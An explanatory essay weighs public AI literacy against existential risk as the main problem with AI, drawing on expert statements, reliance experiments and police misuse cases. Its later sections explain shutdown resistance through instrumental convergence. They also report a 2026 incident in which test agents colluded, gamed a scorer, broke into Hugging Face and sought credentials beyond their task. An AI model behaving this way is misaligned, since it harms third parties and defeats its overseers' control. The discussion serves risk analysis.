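# Is the main problem with AI public understanding and skills, or existential risk?

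## What are the two framings?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people associate with thought, such as writing, translating, reading medical scans or programming. People who worry about AI disagree about the main problem. Some say the public does not understand these systems and lacks the skills to work with them, so the remedy is education and training. Others say attention should go first to catastrophes, including human extinction, that even highly skilled users could not prevent.

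The disagreement was plain in May 2023. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of the leading AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collects replies from academics at British universities. One of them, Maria Liakata, who works on language technology at Queen Mary University of London, agreed that people should discuss and mitigate the risk of extinction. But she wrote that the most severe risks come from "human shortsightedness":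 spreading plausible fakes, relying on AI too heavily, losing jobs to it with no plan for retraining, and handing over so much reasoning to it that people can no longer think critically.

A framing is a way of presenting an issue that defines what the problem is, who is responsible and what they should do. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient takes it. One observer thinks the problem is that nobody taught the patient to check a machine's answers. Another thinks it is that developers cannot control what they build, and worries about the same failure in a system that runs a power grid. They could agree on every fact of the case. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argued that the real answer to warnings of extinction concerns the framing more than any number or probability.

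In the understanding-and-skills framing, the main problem with AI is what people do not know about it or cannot do with it. In the existential-risk framing, attention should go first to AI outcomes that could end or permanently disempower humanity.

| | Understanding and skills | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Misplaced trust, missing skills, uninformed citizens | Extinction, or permanent loss of human control over the future |
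| People responsible | Educators, employers and governments; companies that oversell; users themselves | The few companies building the most advanced systems, and the governments that could restrain them |
| Remedy | Teaching, retraining, public information | Safety research, binding tests and limits, international agreements, perhaps a pause |
| Part for an ordinary person | Learn, check, adapt | Vote and campaign; personal skill with AI changes little |

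### The vocabulary

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill that people need to understand, judge and use AI systems. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, quote an established definition with three parts: evaluating AI critically, communicating and collaborating with it, and using it as a tool. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a student may get excellent essays from a chatbot but be unable to tell when its claims are made up.

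Immediate harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. In his reply to the 2023 statement, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, cited systems in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that research had found to be inaccurate and biased against people of colour, women and people with disabilities.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilization with no recovery. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, but the harm need not be permanent or total. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Writers on both sides of the debate blur the two terms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025)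 found that Bengio appeared to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and that critics of the idea used the terms just as loosely. They propose keeping "existential" mainly for extinction, since most of the debate is about that. This would be tidier, but it would leave out disasters that people might survive. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training and asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The wider sense of "existential", which the philosopher Toby Ord uses, can include such a loss even if people live through it.

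In most accounts, AI could lead to disaster in two ways. The first is through accidents or misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers showed that an AI system built to design medicines could generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their operators do not want and nobody can correct them. This is a concern because it is hard to specify exactly what a machine should do, and because nearly any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and gather resources, so a capable enough system might resist being switched off. Misuse, unlike loss of control, is also an everyday problem that causes immediate harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice to empty a bank account.

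### Three complaints about understanding and skills

Those who say the public is unprepared for AI may mean that people misjudge what it can do, that workers lack skills, or that citizens know too little to hold powerful institutions to account. These problems harm different people, and solving one may not help with another.

Misjudgement usually means over-reliance, which is trusting an AI system's output or actions more than its reliability warrants. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thought in 2023 that people were far more likely to damage themselves and democracy by relying on AI that is "more stupid than smart" than to be killed by a superior machine. Tony Cohn, who studies automated reasoning at Leeds, asked people to treat chatbots as assistants, never as infallible experts. Both were describing the systems of 2023, and much of what Cohn then found lacking, such as reliable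 planning, has since improved a great deal. The complaint still applies, because users get less practice at catching errors when a system is right more often. People may also misjudge AI by underestimating it, and someone who fears extinction can consistently hold this version of the framing.

The complaint about workers is economic. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey feared that companies would adopt AI so fast that the shock to the economy would resemble that of the Covid pandemic. He expected people to find new jobs and skills in the long run, but doubted that society would have enough time for this. Judging AI accurately does little to protect workers from such a shock. A translator, for example, may know exactly what the software can do and still lose her clients.

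The third complaint is about power. Ball thinks political and cultural debate is poorly equipped to criticise technologists' claims, and that Silicon Valley has exploited this weakness. Li and colleagues offer some evidence of what the public misses. They showed 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional AI tool went wrong in one of twelve ways. Participants widely recognised failures visible in the output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures earlier in the process, such as in how developers collect and use data. The researchers conclude that people can use AI competently while knowing nothing of the harmful ways companies develop it. The sample came from an online panel, so the exact proportions may not hold for the whole country, but the gap is a problem for the view that teaching people to use chatbots will also make them watchful citizens.

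### Immediate harms are a different diagnosis

Some people who object to talk of extinction also don't see public understanding and skills as the main problem. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, called the story of superintelligent machines unrealistic and a distraction from the real risks. Her remedy was to hold to account the people and organisations that design, develop and deploy AI, which does not depend on the public knowing more about AI. For example, a lesson in machine learning would not help a traveller whom an automatic passport gate turns away because of her skin colour.

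The same is true of much of what other critics would rather discuss. Bareis and colleagues, who critically reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk, mention the monopoly power of large technology companies, society's dependence on infrastructure those companies own, and the policing of vulnerable groups with AI. Better-informed voters might help with some of this. But the complaint is that certain institutions do wrong, and someone who holds it may well think literacy campaigns put more work on the victims.

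The two groups are easy to confuse because members of both use the distraction argument, which holds that talk of existential risk takes attention and resources away from immediate harms. Some people also hold both diagnoses. Sharkey, for example, blamed the risks of AI mostly on misunderstanding ("the Natural stupidity of believing the hype") and demanded regulation a few lines later.

### From Musk and Hawking to September 2026

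Fear of thinking machines is old, but the present public argument took shape around 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*. That October, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* that he also asked for international regulation. In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also included the view of Rollo Carpenter, who had built a chatbot and expected humans to stay in charge for a good while. In January 2015, Musk, Hawking and dozens of AI experts signed a much calmer open letter that discussed ending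 disease and poverty and called for research on keeping AI safe and controllable.

These were warnings about machines that nobody had built. By 2023 millions of people were using ChatGPT, and the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement came within about ten weeks of each other. In the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might open up discussion. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's phrase about the risk of extinction to the European Parliament.

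The alarm of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and added that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, said his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon was not a senior figure. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, only four months of them at Anthropic, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. But two current Anthropic employees publicly backed him, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers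 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a long-established safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Disclosures that summer had also made the public more receptive to such warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic had each revealed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

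The political response was wider than it had been to earlier warnings from AI staff, according to the Reuters story *‘AI could kill all humans’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Republican leaders of the House showed little urgency. President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, according to Hallas's *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (2026). OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules. By the end of the month, the experts in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their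 own oversight.

*An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) makes the more modest objection that Coxon had not told anybody what to do about the risk. This is a weakness of the existential-risk framing as a public message, because if the remedy lies with a few companies and legislatures, most of the 100 million people who saw the posts have nothing obvious to do.

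### Likelihood, priority and public speech

Arguments about these warnings tend to conflate claims about how likely catastrophe is, what deserves priority, and what is best said in public. A person can accept one of these claims and reject another. The security expert Bruce Schneier, for example, signed the 2023 statement, but two days after its publication he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as something to take seriously without panic. After seeing the headlines, he decided that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and that he should stop signing group statements.

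Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed the same sentence. He told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*, that it sounded true whether one thought the problem was more or less under control or expected AI to kill everyone by default. A text that both men could sign is good evidence that many experts want the subject taken seriously, but poor evidence of how many expect extinction.

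The priority a risk deserves depends on its size as well as its likelihood. Analysts commonly multiply the size of the loss by its probability. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so someone who thinks extinction very improbable may still rank it near the top. Bareis and colleagues doubt that this calculation suits the speculative scenarios in this debate. Priority also depends on whether anything would help. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, considered it prudent to regard superintelligent AI as a threat to human existence. Asked what could prevent it, he answered "Nothing", and thought it would be good to minimise the shorter-term risks for as long as possible.

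Claims about how to discuss AI risk in public are judgements about how audiences will react. The announcement post for the 2023 statement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, expressed the hope of moving existential risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming like cranks. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had signed the statement, warned against "doomerism" in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. By this he meant treating doom as inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". In Congress, a senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility, and that Coxon was wrong. The same lawmaker conceded that Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee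 on it, partly so that the lawmaker's own staff would not have to learn the subject.

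## Why might public misunderstanding be the main danger?

People who misjudge AI systems may hand them decisions that the systems should not make. People who know little about AI may also be unable to object when an institution uses it on them. Either of these arguments for putting public misunderstanding first could be sound even if the other failed.

### Misplaced trust

When the website Edge asked its contributors about machines that think, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015), in *The Singularity*, replied that the idea of AI taking over the world had the marks of an urban legend. He thought it distracted people from a disaster that needed no further breakthroughs. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

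1. Handing a mental task to a machine usually makes sense at the time, because the machine is faster or more accurate.
2. People credit useful machines with more understanding than they have.
3. So people will ask machines to do things they were never fit for, and trust the results when they shouldn't.
4. Meanwhile people lose the skills they have stopped practising, and cannot take over when the machines fail.
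5. The real danger is therefore "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

Dennett called our growing dependence on machines insidious because no one makes an obvious mistake at any step. Few people do long sums on paper when they have a calculator, and drivers who follow satellite navigation usually arrive sooner. He expected medicine to go the same way, because once a diagnostic system outperforms doctors, a doctor who overrules it invites a lawsuit. Yet the total dependence could be enormous. Dennett thought people already relied on the internet so heavily that a crash could destroy society within days, so he too was worried about catastrophe, but one caused by dependence on technology.

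For the second step he pointed to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. According to WashU's *Google’s ‘Sentient’ Chatbot Is Our Self-Deceiving Future*, its creator Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary wanted him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Weizenbaum later wrote that even brief contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But the secretary presumably knew she was typing to a computer, so knowing what a system is may not stop people from confiding in it.

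Recent experiments support the third step. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could answer a question or admit that they did not know. Once they had access to AI advice, they almost stopped admitting it, although the advice was usually wrong. They made more errors and felt more confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still admitted ignorance far less than people without AI. Because the advice was usually wrong, we can infer little from the error rates about ordinary use of a good chatbot. It is more worrying that fluent answers discouraged people from withholding judgement.

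In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct on 75 per cent of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5 per cent of trials, but in about two-thirds of those cases the advice had been right. Out of every 100 trials, they accepted about 15 wrong answers and rejected about 21 correct ones. They were therefore right on at most 64, whereas always following the advice would have made them right on 75.

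These people distrusted the machine fairly often, but at the wrong moments. They lacked what researchers call appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By this definition, rejecting good advice is also a failure, called under-reliance.

Dennett offers no data for the fourth step, only the maxim "Use it or lose it". One of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agreed with him, describing over-reliance as an erosion of judgement that "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". This is an opinion, and losing some skills does little harm. A driver who cannot read a map is worse off only when the navigation fails. The loss matters more when people need the skill to notice the machine's errors. For example, a radiologist who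 no longer reads scans will struggle to check a system that reads them.

### The chess automaton

An essay republished by The Wire Science makes a similar case and adds a remedy. It comes from Future Tense, a partnership of Slate magazine, Arizona State University and the think tank New America. It dates from late 2022 or early 2023, since it mentions a Google engineer who called a chatbot sentient "last summer".

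The essayist's main example is a chess-playing machine from 1770 that toured the world and beat Napoleon and Benjamin Franklin. It was a hoax, with a human player hidden in the box. The essayist writes that people wanted so badly to see intelligence in a machine that they overlooked the obvious explanation for 84 years. In the essayist's view, people today imagine superintelligence where there is only statistics, and the overlooked protection against this is teaching AI literacy in schools and to the wider public.

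The story fits this moral less well than it first appears to. The essayist complains that we "refuse to look inside the box". But Chatfield's *The Trouble with Losing at Chess* describes how the inventor, Wolfgang von Kempelen, opened the cabinet's doors for the Viennese court and showed them the cogs and gears by candlelight. The audience did look inside, and saw what Kempelen wanted them to see. A company that sells AI could likewise teach people about it by showing them what the company wants them to see.

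The audience was also right that the machine played well, because there was a good player inside it. Their mistake was about how it worked. Someone can misunderstand how an AI system works and still rely on it sensibly, or know exactly how engineers train a language model and still misjudge which of its answers to trust. AI literacy covers both how a system works and when to trust it, but teaching people how it works may do little about over-reliance.

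### Authority and reliability

Dennett and the essayist both assumed that the machines understood nothing. The essayist also wrote that chatbots were "no closer to thinking for themselves" than those of the 1960s, and that no AI could harm us unless we explicitly gave it the opportunity.

This is badly out of date as a guide to what AI can do in late 2026. AI systems now produce original results in mathematics and science. Nautilus' *AI Has Already Run Us Over the Cliff* includes the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield's line that we have left behind "a world where humans alone generate knowledge". The claim about opportunity is just as outdated. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and entered computer systems that nobody had given them permission to enter.

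Dennett's version holds up better, because he never said that machines performed badly. He granted that some diagnostic systems were more reliable than any human. By "clueless" he meant that they lacked comprehension. In a later book, quoted in *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024), he warned that we would "over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" and so give them authority beyond their competence. His warning depends on the inference that a machine that does not understand its task will fail once the task strays from what its makers had in mind. That was a reasonable inference in 2015. But current systems do well at many tasks that nobody designed them for, so whether they understand anything is now a much weaker predictor of how well they will perform.

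But the argument doesn't need that inference if we replace "clueless" with a measure of how often a system gets a given task right. A system's authority exceeds its reliability whenever people let it decide without the checks that the stakes require, and this can happen at any level of ability. Suppose a system errs in 10 decisions out of 100 and its users catch half of the errors, so that five get through. A better system errs only once in 100, but its users have stopped checking and now give it 5,000 decisions, so 50 errors get through. The better system also makes 4,950 good decisions, so it may do more good overall, unless one of the 50 errors is a disaster. Summerfield holds something close to this version of the argument. He accepts that AI generates knowledge, but for the immediate future he worries less about the technology than about people's capacity to understand it.

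The restated argument is stronger, but it no longer offers an easy remedy. Teachers can't simply say that machines are stupid, because this is now false and would lead people to reject good advice. General wariness doesn't help much either. With one interface in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and overrode 43.8 per cent of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed more of the correct advice, 77.4 per cent, but overrode only 35.4 per cent of the incorrect advice. They made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, and richer interfaces made them no better at telling good advice from bad. People need to know which answers to check, but this varies with the task and changes with each new model. Trials are needed to find out whether anyone can teach it.

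Dennett's view of extinction seems to have shifted. In 2015 he named the philosopher David Chalmers as one of the illustrious converts who made the urban legend hard to dismiss. Eight years later, both men signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Signing a one-sentence statement is not a retraction, as Bruce Schneier's second thoughts about the same statement showed. Still, anyone who quotes Dennett's 2015 essay as a reason to ignore extinction should know that he later signed the statement.

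### Cases from 2025 and 2026

On 6 November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. West Midlands Police had recommended that visiting fans receive no tickets, partly because of a claim invented by Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted the error in a letter to MPs, weeks after he repeatedly denied to parliament that AI was involved, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, by then a former chief constable, along with three officers and a member of staff.

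It is harder to say how much the invented claim mattered. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states in a summary labelled "AI generated" that the false information led to the ban. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the recommendation, according to *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026). The police tended, that is, to read new information as support for what they already believed. A course on how chatbots make things up might have taught officers to check the claim, but it would not have given them a motive to disprove it.

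Another case did far more damage to one person. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in West Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a bank fraudster. They had run a picture from the suspect's photo ID through Clearview AI, a face-matching service with billions of images, which flagged Lipps. She had never been to North Dakota, according to Janos's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), written for the television channel A&E. Lipps says her bank transactions prove she was in Tennessee, and that she got out after explaining this to a detective for five minutes. By then she had spent five months in jail, or six according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged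 AI facial recognition match* (2026).

Lipps is now suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million in federal court. Fargo's interim police chief conceded that the initial investigation "could have been more complete". His department has adopted a policy on facial recognition, and he said it might file the charges again. If Lipps's account is right, the police treated a lead as conclusive and skipped a check that would have taken minutes. This is the kind of error Dennett's third step predicts, though nobody mistook the software for a mind.

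In the Lipps case, the police needed AI literacy. Lipps was not using AI herself, so understanding it better would not have kept her out of jail. The same is true of the football supporters. The term "public misunderstanding" is imprecise, because the problem often lies with a few officials. Training them would be a much smaller job than educating a country.

But people also give AI responsibility in private, where no official is involved. The Future Tense essayist predicted that AI would kill people once we foolishly put it in charge of something like a suicide prevention hotline. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. She later died. This does not show that the chatbot caused her death, but it came to play this role without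 anyone putting it in charge of a hotline, and no employer or regulator was in a position to object.

### Civic power

Dennett came to see misunderstanding as a political danger too. In an article for The Atlantic, which the blog post *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023) quotes, he wrote that democracy depends on the "informed (not misinformed) consent of the governed". Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, give this idea a fuller argument. They wrote it for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, and they have some stake in the answer, since Duarte's organisation, We and AI, helped to create a free AI course with the Scottish Government. In outline:

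1. Most people know few facts about AI, and stories from science fiction and technology companies fill the gap.
2. These stories influence which risks and policies people discuss, and those with money and an agenda can exploit them.
3. People who cannot separate the stories from the facts cannot effectively contest how institutions use AI.
4. So low AI literacy leaves power with those who already have it, and better literacy would move some of it to the public.

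Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia give two British examples of what such power can achieve. The Home Office dropped a discriminatory algorithm, and during the Covid pandemic the government abandoned its plan to let an algorithm decide A-level grades, the exam results that British universities use to choose students. Both cases show that people can make an institution give up an algorithm, but whether AI literacy was the reason is less clear. A student doesn't need to understand statistics to know that her grade has lost her a university place.

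The Home Office example suits the argument better, because an applicant rarely sees the software that officials use on her case, and she cannot challenge a system she doesn't know about. This kind of ignorance was common in a survey of over 6,000 people in five Western countries, reported in *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks* (Curtis, Gillespie and Lockey, 2022). Three-quarters of respondents used social media, but only 41 per cent knew that it relied on AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, and awareness has surely risen since. But Li and colleagues found in 2026 that people are still often unaware of what goes wrong out of sight.

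The third premise therefore seems right about hidden systems but doubtful about visible ones. The conclusion also depends on evidence that people who learn about AI use what they know. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia cite a media literacy programme that made adolescents more inclined towards civic engagement, and "suppose" that AI literacy would work similarly. But a greater inclination to engage is weak evidence that people would bring successful legal challenges.

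Their most original point is that opinion surveys can miss fears that they don't list. In 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, asked people to pick the greatest risks of AI from a list of nine. The most popular choices were that AI will take people's jobs (45 per cent), that it will erode human creativity and problem-solving (35 per cent) and that humans will lose control of it (34 per cent). Environmental damage was not on the list, so a minister who read the results would have no sign that anyone feared it.

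Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia are right about the list, but a well-informed public would have faced the same nine options. The questionnaire's writers needed to think harder. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia also connect the available answers to marketing and lobbying that play up existential risk. That may explain some of the 34 per cent. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who do not lack AI literacy, might well have chosen the same answer. The figures also do not favour one framing over the other, since almost as many people chose losing control as chose losing human abilities, which was Dennett's worry.

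### Understanding without influence

A serious objection to both arguments is that the public could understand AI very well and still be unable to affect what developers build. The people who make these systems know them best, and even Jacob Coxon ended up resigning and appealing to the public online.

Curtis and colleagues make a milder version of this point. They want more AI literacy, because people who know little about AI cannot engage properly with proposals to govern it. But they argue that education and government regulation "will not be sufficient". The law rarely keeps pace with AI, so the organisations that develop and use it must themselves prevent harm and answer for it. They were writing about harms such as bias and breaches of privacy, but if public understanding cannot stop a company from using a biased hiring tool, it seems unlikely to stop one from training a dangerous model.

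The reply is weakest where the person who understands the system also decides what to do with its output. A patient can check a dose with a pharmacist, and a detective can check a suspect's bank records, but developers and employers make such checks easier or harder. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whom to blame. One feared "unsafe usage by people who don't understand their limitations". Another held the organisations that deploy AI responsible if they ignored known ways to reduce over-reliance, and said they had incentives to do so. I'd rather a police force banned arrests based on a face match alone than relied on tired detectives to remember their training.

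The reply to the civic argument is stronger, but it doesn't make citizens irrelevant. If companies won't restrain themselves, legislators have to, and legislators answer to voters. Those voters don't need to understand AI in detail. Most people who want safe medicines know no pharmacology and leave the testing to a regulator. Dennett's remedies were largely of this kind. According to Maden, he wanted the law to make software advertisements admit the product's shortcomings, much as drug companies list side effects, and to imprison people who make systems that deliberately conceal their gaps. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reported that by 2023 he was calling for a ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. Such laws would protect people who had never studied AI. But somebody has to demand them and notice if they are ineffective, and a public that thinks AI is just a fancy autocomplete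 is unlikely to do either.

Some harms, such as job losses, do not depend on public trust. The models that broke out of their test environments did so without the public relying on them. If a more capable system did the same and its operators could not correct it, careful users would be no safer than careless ones.

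## Why might catastrophe deserve attention first?

The case for putting catastrophe first needs both a plausible route to disaster and a reason to work on preventing it before addressing the harms people already suffer. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think that schools, courts and employers should come first. Events in 2026 have made the routes to disaster easier to believe, but the reason for prioritizing them is less certain because it depends on numbers that nobody knows.

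### Misuse

Few people want to kill on a vast scale, and most of them don't know how. Making a biological weapon normally takes skills that people acquire over years in laboratories, among colleagues who may notice that something is wrong. An AI system that coaches a novice lowers this barrier, and a single release of a contagious disease could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers train their systems to refuse such requests, but the systems have to refuse every time, and people who download a model to their own computers can often undo this training.

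Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, for *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't show that the models would help, since a poor test can't rule out much. A reassuring result is also weak evidence, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because AI companies have already found attackers, including groups with links to states, using AI tools. "We can't be in total denial about those risks", Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, now that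 empirical evidence is starting to appear.

Still, misuse of AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to cause extinction. For example, a disease rarely reaches everyone, and survivors can quarantine, vaccinate and rebuild. Arguments about extinction therefore tend to concern loss of control over AI.

### Loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". It judges that current systems lack the abilities for this, but reports "credible fears" among scientists that some systems may soon behave like an invasive species in computer networks. It adds that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous systems, which would also be misuse.

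The usual account of an AI catastrophe begins with a badly specified goal. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes developers who trained an agent to score points in a racing game, expecting it to win races. Instead, it went round in circles collecting points. This matters little in a game, but Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips, which would take resources from every other human activity to make more of them. It would fight people who tried to stop it, because it couldn't make paper clips if it were switched off.

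The story illustrates instrumental convergence, the principle that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. A system doesn't need to fear death to have a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 90 per cent chance of completing its task if it keeps running, and a 30 per cent chance that its operators switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 63 per cent, but would rise to 90 per cent if it could prevent the shutdown. The calculation is the same whether the task is making paper clips or curing malaria.

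Resisting could also backfire. Suppose that operators always switch the system off if they catch it resisting. If they have an even chance of catching it, resisting gives it a 45 per cent chance of success, and it does better by behaving. If they have only a one-in-ten chance, resisting gives it an 81 per cent chance, and it does better by resisting. A system with the same goal would therefore have reason to obey while it is weak and to resist once it is stronger, which is why people who fear loss of control are not much reassured by the good behaviour of today's models.

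The argument applies to systems that plan towards an outcome and give little weight to anything else. A system that also gave great weight to following instructions, or whose task included stopping on request, would evaluate its options differently. Nobody has shown whether training can reliably produce such a system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are about as pessimistic on this point as anyone. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

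1. Engineers grow modern AI systems through training and do not design them part by part, so they cannot simply read or set a system's goals.
2. Training rewards certain behaviour, but the system may end up wanting something else. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and humans invented sweeteners that supply almost none.
3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, and would want the resources that keep them alive.
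4. It would win any conflict, by means that people cannot predict in detail.
5. Researchers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone. If their methods fail on the first system that is strong enough, they get no second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt.

The fifth step is persuasive, because a system may have reason to behave differently once it is strong enough to succeed. The second is less secure because developers, unlike evolution, can test a model, notice a bad tendency and retrain it, even if the tests are becoming less reliable. The conclusion also depends on every step holding. If each were 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 33 per cent likely. That would be an appalling risk, but it is far from the certainty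 expressed in the book's title.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. OpenAI let outside researchers examine what the agents had done and why. The researchers reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

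OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been assigned a cybersecurity test that included some impossible tasks. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they mistakenly believed that an automatic scorer would also check their methods. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these efforts did not improve their scores.

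No human told the agents to attack anyone. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their assignment, but carried on. OpenAI also found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were pursuing access, information and credentials that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". This is a real example of instrumental convergence, and it arose from the ordinary goal of passing a test.

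The agents showed less sign of self-preservation. Some ended their own runs early to gather information for the others. This is consistent with the theory, in which survival matters only as a means to other goals, but it doesn't resemble the paper-clip machine trying to keep itself running.

OpenAI's supervision failed badly. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until about a week later. One of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and had also seen cases of forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the board or grasp how much the agents' communication mattered. So the incident did involve a lack of understanding, but among a few specialists inside the company rather than the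 public.

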